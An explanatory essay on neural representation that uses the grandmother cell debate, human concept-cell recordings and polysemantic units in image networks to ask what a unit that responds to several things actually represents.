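# What a neuron represents when it responds to several things

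## Units, responses and four questions about them

A neuron represents something, or codes for it, if its activity stands for that thing, such as a face, an edge or a place in a maze. This is a stronger claim than saying that the neuron reacts to faces, because a representation can be wrong, as when the neuron is active but there is no face. Neuroscientists, and more recently people who study the insides of artificial neural networks, usually start investigating such claims by finding out what makes a neuron active. This works well when the neuron responds to one kind of thing, but often it responds to several that seem unrelated, such as cats and cars. Does it stand for one of them, both, something broader that includes both, or nothing anyone could name?

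The puzzle arises in both brains and artificial networks, but it is easier to see in artificial networks because a researcher can read every number inside them.

### What a unit computes

An artificial network is a large collection of simple computing elements, or units, with connections between them. (The word "unit" can also cover a single neuron in a brain.) Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the calculation that nearly all such units share. A unit takes the activity of each unit that feeds into it, multiplies it by the weight of the connection and adds up the products. It then puts the sum through an activation function f:

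activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming activities and the w's are the weights. A common choice for f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in which three earlier units have activities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit that reads them with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another unit reads the same activities with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.0, so ReLU sets its activation to zero. The two units respond differently to the same input only because their weights differ.

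A unit outputs a single number, which doesn't indicate which inputs produced it. If whiskers in one picture and headlights in another both bring the unit's sum to 8, later units receive an 8 from it in both cases.

Units are arranged in layers. Input units hold the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Output units hold the result, such as one unit for each category the network can assign. Hidden units are in the layers between, and each hidden layer takes its input from the layer before it. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a "neuron" is usually a filter, which is one set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use the word only for the filter at a single position.

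The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. Each training step shows the network an example, compares its output with the desired output, and changes every weight slightly to bring the two closer. Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating these changes, and training repeats the step hundreds of thousands of times or more. The desired outputs apply only to the output units and don't specify what a hidden unit in the middle of the network should respond to, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

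### One unit for each thing, or many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described the simplest scheme for representing entities as one computing element for each entity. They called this a local representation, though psychologists now usually say "localist". In a distributed representation, by contrast, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities.

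A practical advantage of the distributed scheme is that it generalises automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the weight changes for chimpanzees also affect gorillas, and the network will tend to predict that gorillas like onions too. With a separate unit for each ape, that generalisation would need an extra mechanism, such as letting activity spread from the chimpanzee unit to its neighbours. But many units would then be active for each ape, and Hinton and colleagues conceded that this makes the two schemes hard to tell apart.

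Whether a unit belongs to a localist scheme also depends on which entities the scheme is meant to represent. Plaut and McClelland show this in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* with a well-known model of reading, which has a layer of units for letters in particular positions and above it a layer of units for words. The word "time" activates four letter units, and the unit for an initial "t" would be just as active for "tape". The letter layer is therefore localist if the entities are letters and distributed if they are words.

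On either picture, it is not very surprising that a unit responds to more than one thing. The initial "t" unit responds to hundreds of words, all of which clearly begin with "t". The hard cases are units whose triggers don't seem to have anything in common.

### The cat and car neuron

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, an online journal that hosted a collaborative effort to go through them one by one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out this programme, describes a neuron labelled 4e:55 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs.

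Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron responds to something the three have in common, such as a curve or sheen that a person wouldn't think to look for. They used feature visualisation, in which a program alters an image step by step to drive one neuron's activity as high as it can. Everything that ends up in the image is there because it raised the activity, so the method gives better evidence of a causal link than photographs that happen to score high. For 4e:55 it produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and they saw no subtle feature shared by all of these.

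A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several inputs that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it responds to one kind of thing. The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap.

Other networks also have neurons like 4e:55. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 findings by Dreyer and colleagues in another image classifier, ResNet50. One of its neurons was highly active for lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, so it makes sense that one neuron responds to both, but its response to the birds is harder to explain.

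As that case suggests, whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends partly on who sorts its triggers into categories, and how finely. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the categories are groups such as mammals but polysemantic if they are species. The usual description of 4e:55 as a cat and car neuron also depends on such a choice. It puts a cat's face and a cat's legs in one category, although they look nothing alike, because people have a word for the whole animal.

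Neuroscientists have a related term, mixed selectivity, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the two. A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to combinations of task variables, and these variables need not be as unrelated as cats and cars.

### Four things "represents" might mean

Suppose a researcher announces that some unit represents cats. There are at least four questions the announcement could be answering.

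One question is what activates the unit. The answer is a response profile, which lists inputs and how strongly the unit responds to each. Showing the network enough pictures will produce such a profile.

Another question is what the unit's activity carries information about, meaning what someone could infer from knowing that the unit is active. This depends on the unit's response profile and on which pictures the network receives. In a collection of photographs with no cars, activity in a unit that responds to cats and cars is strong evidence of a cat.

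Another question is what later parts of the network do with a unit's activity. Response profiles and measures of information can't answer this, because a unit might carry information that nothing downstream uses. Researchers usually test this by switching the unit off, or forcing it on, and looking for a change in what the network does.

The last question is what the unit has the function of representing. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. If units have functions in a similar sense, a unit can respond to things it does not have the function of representing.

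Published definitions combine these in different ways. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, list correlation with the thing represented, a characteristic effect on behaviour, and a purpose that the behaviour serves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the insides of networks, define a neuron as polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two concepts and intervening on those responses also influences the network's behaviour in connection with both. This definition is considerably stricter than that of Olah and colleagues, and a list of the images that activate 4e:55 would not be enough to meet it.

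### Information, usability and use

The most careful account of these differences is *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), by a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They sort the ways researchers talk about representation into three levels, and they insist that the levels are not a ranking.

At the level of information, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence is not accidental. This standard is so easy to meet that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The usage works well for much of machine learning, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is, even though it carries as much information about the cup's position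 as anyone else's.

At the next level, usability, a state has to carry information that is relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the rest of the system could use, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to tell a cup from a shoe, but not in a form that a simple decoder can extract. Researchers often test for a usable format with a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum, roughly as one more unit could. Considering goals also makes it possible for a representation to be wrong. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds to both faces and outlets, then at the level of information it represents "face or outlet" and is correct both times. If its task is to detect other people, its response to the outlet is an error. But the researcher chose that task, and Baker and colleagues admit that nothing at this level settles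 a disagreement about which task is the right one.

At the level of use, a state counts as a representation only if it affects later processing or behavior. There is strong evidence that the fusiform face area, a patch of the human brain that responds to faces, meets this condition. Electrical stimulation there produces face-like experiences, and damage there impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. But showing that a state has effects may not reveal what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the snap at prey, but whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects" is still disputed.

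This scheme has no separate level for function. Function enters through the choice of task, and through some philosophers' view that a state counts as used only if that use has a history of selection.

Baker and colleagues also polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference about the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some said they think in terms of actual use but publish claims about usability. Nobody reported publishing at a higher level than they think. The poll was informal, so it is weak evidence.

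In a larger survey, *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short descriptions of brain recordings. In one, a brain area responded to both faces and houses. In another, an area that responds to faces responded once to a house. Participants rated whether the activity represented the stimulus, carried information about it, responded to it, and so on. They were unsure which cases involved representation, and preferred plain causal words such as "responding". Favela and Machery suggested that the concept of representation may need to be reformed or even eliminated. In a commentary, Richmond (2023) argues that this suggestion rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. Hesitation over a short description is also weak grounds for dropping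 a word, because respondents may simply be unsure which of the four questions the experimenter means.

### An invented unit

Real units are messy and people argue about the data, so it helps to have an imaginary unit whose numbers are all given. This one, U, is a hidden unit in a middle layer of an image classifier, and it counts as active when its activation exceeds 5.

| What the image shows | Mean activation of U | Images on which U is active |
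|---|---|---|
| Cat faces | 8 | 90% |
| Car fronts | 7 | 80% |
| Foxes | 3 | 10% |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The table gives only U's response profile. It doesn't show how often the network receives each kind of picture, what later layers do when U is active, or how training produced U's weights. At least five answers to what U represents are compatible with the table, and they differ on which of U's activations are mistakes.

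U might represent cats, since it responds to them most strongly and most often. If so, U is in error whenever a car front activates it, which happens for four in every five car fronts. This error rate doesn't rule out the possibility that U represents cats, just as a smoke alarm that goes off for most burnt toast is still an alarm for fires.

U might represent both cats and cars, with two separate contents, just as "bank" has two meanings. Its activations for cats and for cars could then both be correct. Something other than U, perhaps the activity of neighbouring units, would have to determine which content applies on a given occasion.

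Or it might have one content, "cat or car", which is correct if either is present. This differs from the previous answer because a unit with this content never means cat in particular, so its neighbours don't have to settle which one it means. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, express a common unease about such contents, which is that cat and car each seem to be a feature, while "cat+car" seems to be a mixture of features. Another worry, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, is that if "or" is allowed, the content could be extended to include foxes as well, and so on until U can no longer be wrong about anything.

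Perhaps U represents something broader, such as two bright round patches on either side of a narrower middle part. Eyes and a nose fit that description, and so do headlights and a grille. A fox might fit it less well, which would explain the middling 3, and the foxes that do activate U might not be errors. Nothing in the table is evidence against this answer for U, although feature visualisation was evidence against a similar one for 4e:55.

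The remaining possibility is that U represents nothing by itself. The network might represent a cat by activating U together with units that respond to fur, and a car by activating U together with units that respond to wheels. U would then be part of both patterns without meaning "cat" or "car", just as the letter "t" is part of "time" and "tape" without having the meaning of either word.

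## Responding to many things and coding for one: the grandmother cell dispute

The claim that U represents cats, even though most car fronts also activate it, depends on a difference between what a unit responds to and what it codes for. Researchers have argued about that difference for decades in debates over grandmother cells. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one particular person or thing, such as your grandmother. If people had such cells for everyone and everything they know, the brain's code would be localist at that level. Most neuroscientists think it isn't. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks they dismiss the idea for bad reasons. One is that they assume a neuron that responds to several things also codes for several things.

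### "Blur" and "blue"

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), Bowers distinguishes what a neuron codes for from what it responds to. In a line that Plaut and McClelland quote, he writes that the critical question is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", not whether it responds to more than one. In models that everyone agrees are localist, units regularly respond to things they don't stand for, so a neuron's response to several things is not, by itself, evidence that it codes for several things. Bowers adds that a few neurons respond very selectively to familiar people and objects. He concludes that the findings of neuroscience are compatible with localist models, a weaker claim than that the brain itself is localist.

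His example of the premise about models comes from the interactive activation model of reading, described earlier, which James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. It has layers of units for strokes, letters and words, and each letter unit excites the units for words that have that letter in that position. The word "blur" activates the units for an initial "b", a second "l", a third "u" and a final "r". All four excite the word unit for "blur", and the first three also excite the word unit for "blue". If every weight and every letter unit's activity were 1, the "blur" unit would receive an input of 4 and the "blue" unit an input of 3. The model's real weights are different, and its word units also inhibit one another, but the "blue" unit still becomes partly active when the model is shown "blur".

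McClelland and Rumelhart built this unit to stand for "blue", and nobody concludes from its partial response to "blur" that it means "blue or blur". "Blur" has its own unit, which becomes more active. The partial response is a side effect of how a unit adds up its weighted inputs, since an input that resembles the right one produces a similar sum.

The example shows that a unit can respond to things it does not code for. But it is easy to say what the "blue" unit codes for because its designers decided that in advance. Nobody labelled the neurons in a brain, so Bowers needs some other fact about a neuron to determine what it codes for.

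### What "codes for" could mean

Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 to Bowers's argument, which was built on McClelland's own model. They objected that Bowers never defined "codes for", and suggested he might be referring to where a system keeps its knowledge.

Networks of this kind store knowledge in their connections, and a pattern of activity is only what those connections produce for a particular input. In the interactive activation model, the knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections between one word unit and its four letters. Removing that unit would stop the model from recognizing "time" as a word but leave its knowledge of every other word intact. In a different network, the same knowledge might be spread over the connections of many units that each also help with other words, so removing one unit would slightly impair recognition of many words.

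This reading makes sense of Bowers's denial that the letter layer contains distributed representations of words, although by the usual definition it does. He argued that the pattern over the letters can't do the job that the word unit does. Plaut and McClelland thought this was mistaken as a claim about activity, because an early stage of processing, such as the retina, need not be able to do the work of a later one. But Bowers is right if the claim is about knowledge, because nothing in the letter layer distinguishes "time" from a string of letters that isn't a word.

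The definition is useful because researchers can test it in an artificial network by deleting units. Deleting the "blue" unit should make the model lose "blue" but keep "blur". Deleting the unit for an initial "t" should impair every word that begins with "t", so that unit doesn't code for any one of them. But the definition is a problem for Bowers, because his evidence about brains consists of recordings of activity, and Plaut and McClelland point out that either arrangement of knowledge can produce activity in many units at once. Researchers can't remove one neuron from a person and then check who the person no longer recognises. Even if they could, the loss might make no difference, because most localist theories assume that the brain keeps several copies of each dedicated unit.

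Page (2017), another supporter of localist models, does define them in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*. He calls a model localist for a type of entity, such as words or faces, if every familiar example has at least one unit that responds maximally to it, and if this peak of activity signals the detection of that example in a way that matters for the task.

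Without that last requirement, the definition would cover too many units. Almost any unit with graded responses has some input that excites it most, even in a thoroughly distributed network. For U, that input is cat faces. U would be a cat unit in Page's sense if its peak response signaled to the rest of the network that a cat is there, and if the other familiar categories had units of their own. The table for U doesn't show whether either condition holds.

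### Tulips and toast

A definition of "codes for" would still not settle what counts as one thing. A code is localist only relative to a list of entities. A model of reading can take that list from a dictionary, but Plaut and McClelland argued that there is no comparable source for the world at large.

Plaut and McClelland started with two easy cases, McClelland's own grandmother and Plaut's 2001 Volkswagen Jetta, each of which is clearly one thing. Then they asked about one of the tulips in a vase on McClelland's dining table, and about a piece of toast they imagined Bowers eating on the morning of 28 February 2009. Bowers encountered that piece of toast only once, so he can't already have had a unit for it and must have recognised it from his experience of other toast. A localist theory therefore has to allow units for classes of things, such as toast in general.

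But toast varies in its bread, how it is toasted and what goes on top. A localist theory could add a unit for each variety, but it has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, two pieces of toast that differ in a way that sometimes matters will share a unit. The localist might instead propose a unit for every piece of toast ever eaten, with all of them helping to recognise the next one. Plaut and McClelland replied that this abandons the localist theory, because the knowledge of what toast is would then lie in the connections of a great many units. Distributed patterns avoid the problem because two pieces of toast can share most of a pattern and differ in the rest, and experience can adjust how much they share.

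Bowers answered the same year and repeated the answer some years later in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. He says the theory is only about familiar categories. McClelland needs a unit for that particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. If he can't, a unit for tulips in general is enough, and he identifies a tulip when that unit's activity passes some threshold. The look of the individual flower comes from all the other neurons active at the same time throughout the visual system.

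Restricting the theory to familiar things protects it from one common objection. Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded from face-selective neurons in monkeys while the animals looked at human faces. They found neurons that each tracked one dimension of a 50-dimensional space of faces, and about 200 neurons together identified the face. They concluded that single cells don't encode individual faces. Tsao added in an interview that nobody has enough cells for the six billion people they might recognise. But as Bowers points out, the monkeys had never met the people whose faces they saw. No localist theory predicts that a monkey will have a cell for a stranger, so the experiment doesn't test his hypothesis.

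The restriction is less successful as a way of saying what counts as one thing. "What a person can identify" is a standard that an experimenter could measure, which Bowers had not offered before, but it varies between people and occasions. A tulip grower can tell apart varieties that McClelland can't, and McClelland might ignore the difference between two tulips on most days but notice it when one has wilted. The reply doesn't explain how to treat these distinctions, which matter only in some contexts. Max Coltheart, commenting below Bowers's post, objected to the word "category". He said that your grandmother is one person and not a class of things, so a cell for a class is not a grandmother cell, however narrow the class is. Bowers replied that neurons can be selective at different levels, some for hands in general and some for one actress. That is plausible, but it means the theory doesn't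 predict which level a given neuron belongs to.

The problem with the threshold is that someone has to set it. In the table for U, the unit counted as active above 5, and both cat faces and car fronts usually passed that threshold. At 7.5, the average cat face would pass and the average car front would not. An observer who is free to choose the threshold can make many units look like detectors of one thing. Bowers's reply works only if something in the brain applies the threshold, such as a later neuron that doesn't fire until the tulip cell reaches a certain rate. The threshold would then be partly a property of the later neuron, and it wouldn't appear in a list of what the tulip cell responds to.

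### Sparsity and perplexity

Plaut and McClelland also thought that Bowers's vocabulary conflated two properties. He had distinguished dense codes (many active units, each responding to unrelated things), coarse codes (many active units, each responding to similar things) and sparse codes (few active units, each responding to unrelated things). They proposed two separate scales: sparsity, the fraction of neurons that a given thing activates, and perplexity, the degree to which the things that activate a given neuron are unrelated.

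Sparseness and perplexity can vary independently. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, are active when the animal is in a particular spot. Few are active at once, so the code is sparse. Yet the same cell can be active in completely different spots in two very similar-looking enclosures, which makes it high in perplexity.

For a polysemantic unit, perplexity is the scale that matters, and it shows a limit of Bowers's argument. He argues that a unit responds to things it doesn't code for because they resemble the thing it does code for, as "blur" shares three letters with "blue". A fox's face looks somewhat like a cat's, so U's weak response to foxes could easily be the same kind of side effect. But a car front activates U almost as strongly as a cat face does, and for the real neuron 4e:55, Olah and colleagues looked for a shared visual feature and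 found none. Anyone who claims that such a unit codes only for cats will need a reason other than resemblance to discount its response to cars.

### Cells for actresses and towers

Recordings from people with epilepsy revived the idea of the grandmother cell. When drugs don't control the seizures, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain for several days to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to look at pictures during that time. Many of the electrodes are in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported cells there that responded to one person or landmark across very different pictures. These neurons are now called concept cells.

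One cell responded to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to other actresses or other blonde women. Another responded to Halle Berry in various guises and to her printed name. A cell in a later experiment responded to photographs of Saddam Hussein, his written name and a computer voice pronouncing it. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a review, describes a cell that fired only once every two seconds on average and produced 45% of its spikes in the session in response to a picture of Stonehenge. Researchers could usually tell from cells like these which person a patient was looking at, but not which photograph of that person. This is good evidence that the cells respond to who or what is in the picture rather than to how the picture looks.

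Page notes that the supplementary data for the Aniston cell suggest it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Other cells responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmarks, or to a spider and a snake but to no other animals. Each cell may represent something that unites the pair, such as famous towers or frightening animals. It may instead have two contents, or the patient may have come to associate the two things. The recordings don't favour any of these explanations.

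Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. They pointed out that some of the cells responded to more than one person, and that a short session tests only a tiny part of what a patient's cells might respond to. They also argued that if each cell responded to just one of the many thousands of things a person knows, an experimenter with a hundred or so pictures would almost never find the right one. They found it repeatedly, so each cell probably responds to more than one thing. Science writers were less careful, and according to *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother cell idea, their stories about the "Jennifer Aniston cell" did a lot to revive it.

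Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, went further than Bowers and claimed that localist representation occurs throughout the brain. He calls a unit localist if its activity has "meaning and interpretation" without reference to what other units are doing. By this test, the letter units of the interactive activation model are localist, although each serves many words, because each has a label that one can read separately. Roy also counts as localist the cells in the retina that respond to edges at a certain angle, and the cells for the two towers and for the spider and the snake.

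Roy's main evidence is an experiment by Cerf and colleagues (2010). For each patient, they found four neurons that responded selectively to four different images. They showed the patient two of those images superimposed, each at 50% visibility, and asked the patient to bring out one by thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a computer adjusted the picture based on how fast the four neurons were firing. Patients made the target fully visible in 596 of 864 trials (69%), ended up with the wrong image in 202, and ran out of time in 66. Roy considered a rise in the Aniston cell's firing equivalent to the patient saying "I am thinking about" Aniston.

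The experiment is impressive, and it shows that these cells respond to what a person attends to as well as what is in front of their eyes. But it is a poor demonstration that a neuron's firing has meaning on its own. The computer compared the firing of one neuron with that of another, and its interpretation was reliable partly because only four images were possible. If Lisa Kudrow had been one of the four, firing in the Aniston cell would have been ambiguous. The test also doesn't help to decide whether a given neuron is a cat unit, a cat-or-car unit or a letter unit, since all three can pass it. U passes because anyone who knows its response profile can infer "probably a cat or a car" from its activity alone.

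### How many things does one cell respond to?

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used the argument from luck to estimate *a*, the fraction of all the things a person knows that will activate a typical cell. Their data came from 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients, with an average of 42 units and 88 images per session. For a strict grandmother cell, *a* would be 1 divided by the number of things the person knows, while for a fully distributed code it would be about one half.

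They began by treating every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then used Bayes' rule to update on what a cell did. If it responded to r of the S images shown, the probability density for a becomes:

f(a | r) = (S + 1) × C(S, r) × aʳ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

Here C(S, r) is the number of ways of choosing r images out of S. For a cell that responded to 1 image of 88, the most likely value of a is 1/88, or about 1.1%, and the average over all possible values is 2/90, or about 2.2%. Even for a cell that responded to none of the images, the average is 1/90. In someone who knows 30,000 things, a cell with that value would respond to more than 300 of them.

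Single cells therefore provide rather little evidence, so Waydo and colleagues combined all the cells in a session. Their calculation used how many cells responded to anything and how many images at least one cell responded to. When they counted a response only if the firing rate rose at least five standard deviations above its normal level, with at least two spikes, the average estimate of a was 0.54%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it was 1.2%. They concluded that the true value probably lies between 0.2% and 1%.

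An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different objects, and 0.54% of that is roughly 50 to 150. On this estimate, the Aniston cell would respond to dozens of other things that the patient was never shown. The region has about a billion neurons, so by the same percentage a typical object would activate around 5 million of them.

Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland showed arithmetically that this cannot be right. The estimate is of distinct things, so if each cell responded to only one, a person could know at most 500 things, even at the lowest plausible value of a, 0.2%.

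Waydo and colleagues' assumption that all the cells were equally selective is easier to question. It implies that about 16 cells in a typical session should have responded to something, but the real average was about 8. The number of images that got a response was close to the prediction, so fewer cells accounted for the responses, as one would expect if some cells are much more selective than others. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, inferred two populations of cells from the 2005 data. They also argued that a grandmother-cell code can be efficient, but only if other cells give a distributed code of the same input.

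Waydo and colleagues thought their figure was probably too high, because electrodes miss neurons that never fire and because the pictures were of things the patients knew well. They also suggested that the cells may signal whether something is familiar or recent, and not what it is. In that case the relevant list might be a few hundred things currently in memory, and 0.54% of a few hundred is only one or two. The range of 50 to 150 therefore depends as much on the assumed length of the list as on the recordings.

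A later experiment found far less selectivity. Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, suspected that showing the same pictures repeatedly makes neurons more selective. So they recorded from 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala while patients told objects apart in a single, more natural viewing session. On average, a neuron encoded 26% of the objects. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. In the amygdala, the figures were 30% and 19%.

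The gap between 26% and 0.54% is too large to be due to chance. Repeated viewing may explain some of it, and so may the test for a response, since lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to three doubled Waydo's estimate. The objects a typical neuron encoded came from several different categories, which bears more directly on Bowers's argument. Resemblance is a natural explanation when a cell for one actress responds to another, but not when a cell responds to things of quite different kinds.

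### Recordings from models whose code is known

A cell that responds to 50 or more things might still be a grandmother cell. One way to check is to record from the units of a model that is localist by design, as if they were neurons, and see how many things each unit responds to.

Gubian and colleagues (2017) did this with the Spatial Coding Model, a model of reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. Bowers (2017) summarises the result in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*. With settings that let the model identify words correctly, each unit responded to about 50 words. The unit for "dog" responded most to "dog", but "log", "fog" and "jog" also raised its activity above the baseline. Fifty words out of 30,000 is 0.17%, which is just below the range that Waydo and colleagues gave for the human cells. So units that each code for one word can look about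 as unselective as the human cells, whose unselectivity was taken to show that they weren't grandmother cells.

Page did something similar for a much less selective set of neurons. Abbott, Rolls and Tovée (1996) had recorded from 14 cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys looking at faces. Each cell added roughly the same amount of information about which face the monkey was seeing, so the number of faces one could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of cells. They took this as proof that the code was "truly distributed", because if each face had its own cell, the number of faces would grow only in proportion to the number of cells.

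Page thought they had overlooked what a localist cell does when the face it codes for is absent. Suppose he has a cell for his great-aunt, who looked like his grandmother. It will respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother and hardly at all to a picture of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. Someone who knows only that cell's activity can tell which of the two pictures he is looking at, although the cell codes for neither person. A handful of such cells, each for a different person, will quickly narrow down who is in the picture.

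To test this he built a network with 110 units, one for each of 110 photographs of faces, with every photograph reduced to 50 numbers. The input to each unit depended on how far the face on show was from the face that the unit had learned:

input = 2 − (distance between the two faces) + noise

The units then competed, and the first to reach a fixed level of activity identified the face. The network identified every face correctly. Page next recorded from up to 14 units at a time, always leaving out the unit for the face being shown, because an experimenter would be very unlikely to find it by chance. He found the same exponential growth. Each unit added between 0.23 and 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits for the monkeys' cells. The reasoning of Abbott and colleagues would imply that 100 of his units could represent at least 150 million faces and that his network is highly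 distributed, but it has one unit per face.

These simulations show that localist and distributed codes can produce the same response profile, so researchers can't identify the code from the profile alone. Recordings that are equally likely under both theories give no reason to prefer either, and the simulations don't show that the brain's code is localist.

The same is true of measures that reduce a profile to a single number. To get past the dispute, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, had suggested that researchers simply report how sparse a code is. They argued that localist and distributed codes are hard to separate in real data and seem to lie on one continuum. Page calculated their measure for his localist network. It runs from +1 for strict grandmother cells to −1 when every unit responds fully to everything, and the network scored −0.23. On two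 other indices, where anything above about 0.60 is supposed to indicate a very distributed code, it scored 0.85. Sparseness is reasonable to report if the question is how many neurons respond to an object, but it doesn't answer the question Bowers asked.

In both simulations, the extra responses are only to things that resemble the right one, because Gubian's words share letters and Page's stimuli are all faces. Neither model produces a unit like 4e:55, or like the neurons of Valdez and colleagues that responded across several categories.

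### Peaks and regions

Newer recordings from patients suggest that some cells respond to a range of similar things. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, showed 14 patients 500 pictures from 50 categories. In the ventral temporal cortex, which processes the appearance of objects, the response at many recording sites rose steadily along some visual dimension, for example from natural things to artificial ones. Cao and colleagues used these dimensions to build a space in which similar objects lie close together. Single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, by contrast, each responded to objects within a particular region of that space.

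Cao and colleagues (2025) described neurons that responded to groups of similar faces, whoever the people were and whether or not they were familiar. The group a neuron responded to also predicted how it would respond to faces it hadn't been tested on. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of code for objects in four experiments with 3,173 neurons.

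On the most natural reading, such a neuron represents something broader than any of the things that activate it, which was one of the possible answers for U. The finding about familiarity is also a difficulty for Bowers, whose theory assigns cells only to familiar things. It doesn't refute him, though, because Page's great-aunt cell also has a region, made up of everyone who looks like her, and would respond predictably to strangers in it. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter would have to test whether the response peaks at one familiar face and falls off in every direction, or whether the region has no such peak.

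An experiment with monkeys came close to doing this, and Page calls it his favourite evidence for localist coding. Sakai, Naya and Miyashita (1994) trained the animals to associate pairs of visual patterns that they could alter in small steps. They found cells that responded more to both members of a trained pair than to other patterns, and the response weakened as they altered a pattern away from the version the monkey had learned. The cells were evidently tuned to the learned patterns, but each was tuned to two patterns, linked by the monkey's training. If such a cell codes for one thing, it codes for the pair.

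## Naming a unit from what activates it

A patient with electrodes can look at a few hundred pictures in a session, and the electrodes reach only a few dozen cells. Artificial networks don't have these limits, so researchers can run a million pictures through a network, record how every unit responds, and have a program find the category or phrase that fits each unit best. They have named hundreds of thousands of units this way. The names usefully summarize how the units respond, but different methods often give the same unit different names, and some give high scores to names that are badly wrong.

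### Three measures of fit

The class selectivity index compares two averages. For a category A, it is:

index = (mean for A − mean for the rest) / (mean for A + mean for the rest)

Each mean is the unit's average activation over the pictures in that group. The index is 1 if only pictures in A activate the unit, and 0 if A and the rest activate it equally. A researcher can then name the unit after the category that activates it most on average.

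To measure precision among top responses, a researcher takes only the 60 pictures that activate the unit most and counts how many show the same kind of thing. If 50 of them show lamps, the unit's precision for lamps is 50/60, or 0.83. Zhou and colleagues used this measure in 2015 and called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a measure that also considers where in the picture a unit is active. They gathered pictures with labels on individual pixels, so that a patch of a black cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The labels covered more than a thousand concepts. For each unit, they marked the positions where its activation was in the top 0.5% across the whole collection. They then compared the marked area with the area that had a particular label:

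overlap = (area both active and labelled) / (area active, labelled or both)

This ratio is usually called intersection over union, or IoU. It is 1 if the two areas match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04.

That is a low bar, since an active area and a labelled area of the same size need to share only about 8% of their area to pass. But scores are low partly because so little of each picture counts as active. A unit whose active area lay entirely inside a concept that covers 5% of the collection would still score only about 0.1.

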